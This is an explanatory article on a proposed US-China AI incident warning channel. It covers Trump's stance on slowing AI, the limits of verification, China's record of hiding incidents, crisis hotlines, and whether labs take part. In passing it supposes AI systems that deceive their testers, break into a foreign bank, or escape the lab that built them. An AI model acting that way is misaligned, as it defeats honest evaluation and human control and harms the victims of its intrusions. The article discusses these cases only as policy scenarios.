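Trump has rejected slowing AI development, which a shared standard on pacing would require, arguing that China wasn't slowing down either, according to the Trivium China Podcast. He told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. He also said in Shenzhen that people had to watch it carefully. He could agree to a warning channel without contradicting any of these statements, but not to a binding limit on training.

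Verification could in principle address Trump's argument about China. If reliable checks showed that Chinese labs had slowed down too, the United States would no longer be slowing down alone. But Trump has not said that he would accept a slowdown on those terms, and the checks don't exist yet. Democrats who want stricter rules will soon control Congress, but they can't negotiate with Beijing on his behalf. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the midterm elections. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

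Kendra Schaefer of Trivium raises the opposite problem, that China might not report its own accident. According to the podcast's summary of her interview, only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases, and its handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would "shut the door rather than share what happened". In January 2020, for example, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. A local official who feared punishment could hide an AI accident from Beijing as well as from Washington.

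The comparison works best for an accident that stays inside China, since other countries would have few ways to find out. If a Chinese agent broke into an American bank, the bank would have its own logs, and silence from Beijing would make the intrusion look deliberate. The channel is therefore more likely to carry news of cross-border accidents than of a model that deceived its testers in Hangzhou, although standards writers could learn more from the deception. American labs have not always been forthcoming either, as the Australian government's complaint about OpenAI shows.

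Existing hotlines between the two countries are another reason for caution. When the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing may have declined to show anger, and a better phone line would not have changed that. The September agreement also included faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so both governments evidently see a problem there too.

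### The labs' place in the talks

Neither government has announced a role for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or any other lab in the dialogue. The named participants are Bessent, He and the two presidents. Labs may have advised officials privately, but there is no public evidence that they take part in the talks or approve the text.

Excluding the companies has some advantages. Governments can agree on a warning without settling the distillation dispute, and DeepSeek doesn't have to negotiate with a competitor that wants to restrict its access to chips. It would also be odd for a company to decide whether its own accident was serious enough to report to a foreign government.

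Officials will usually learn about an escaped agent from the lab that lost it or from the victim. They would also need the labs' help to exchange useful test methods. It might work for each government to name a technical institute and require its labs to report to it. The two institutes would then talk to each other. CAISI could fill this role for the United States, but Beijing would have to choose an institute because CAISI has no exact Chinese counterpart.
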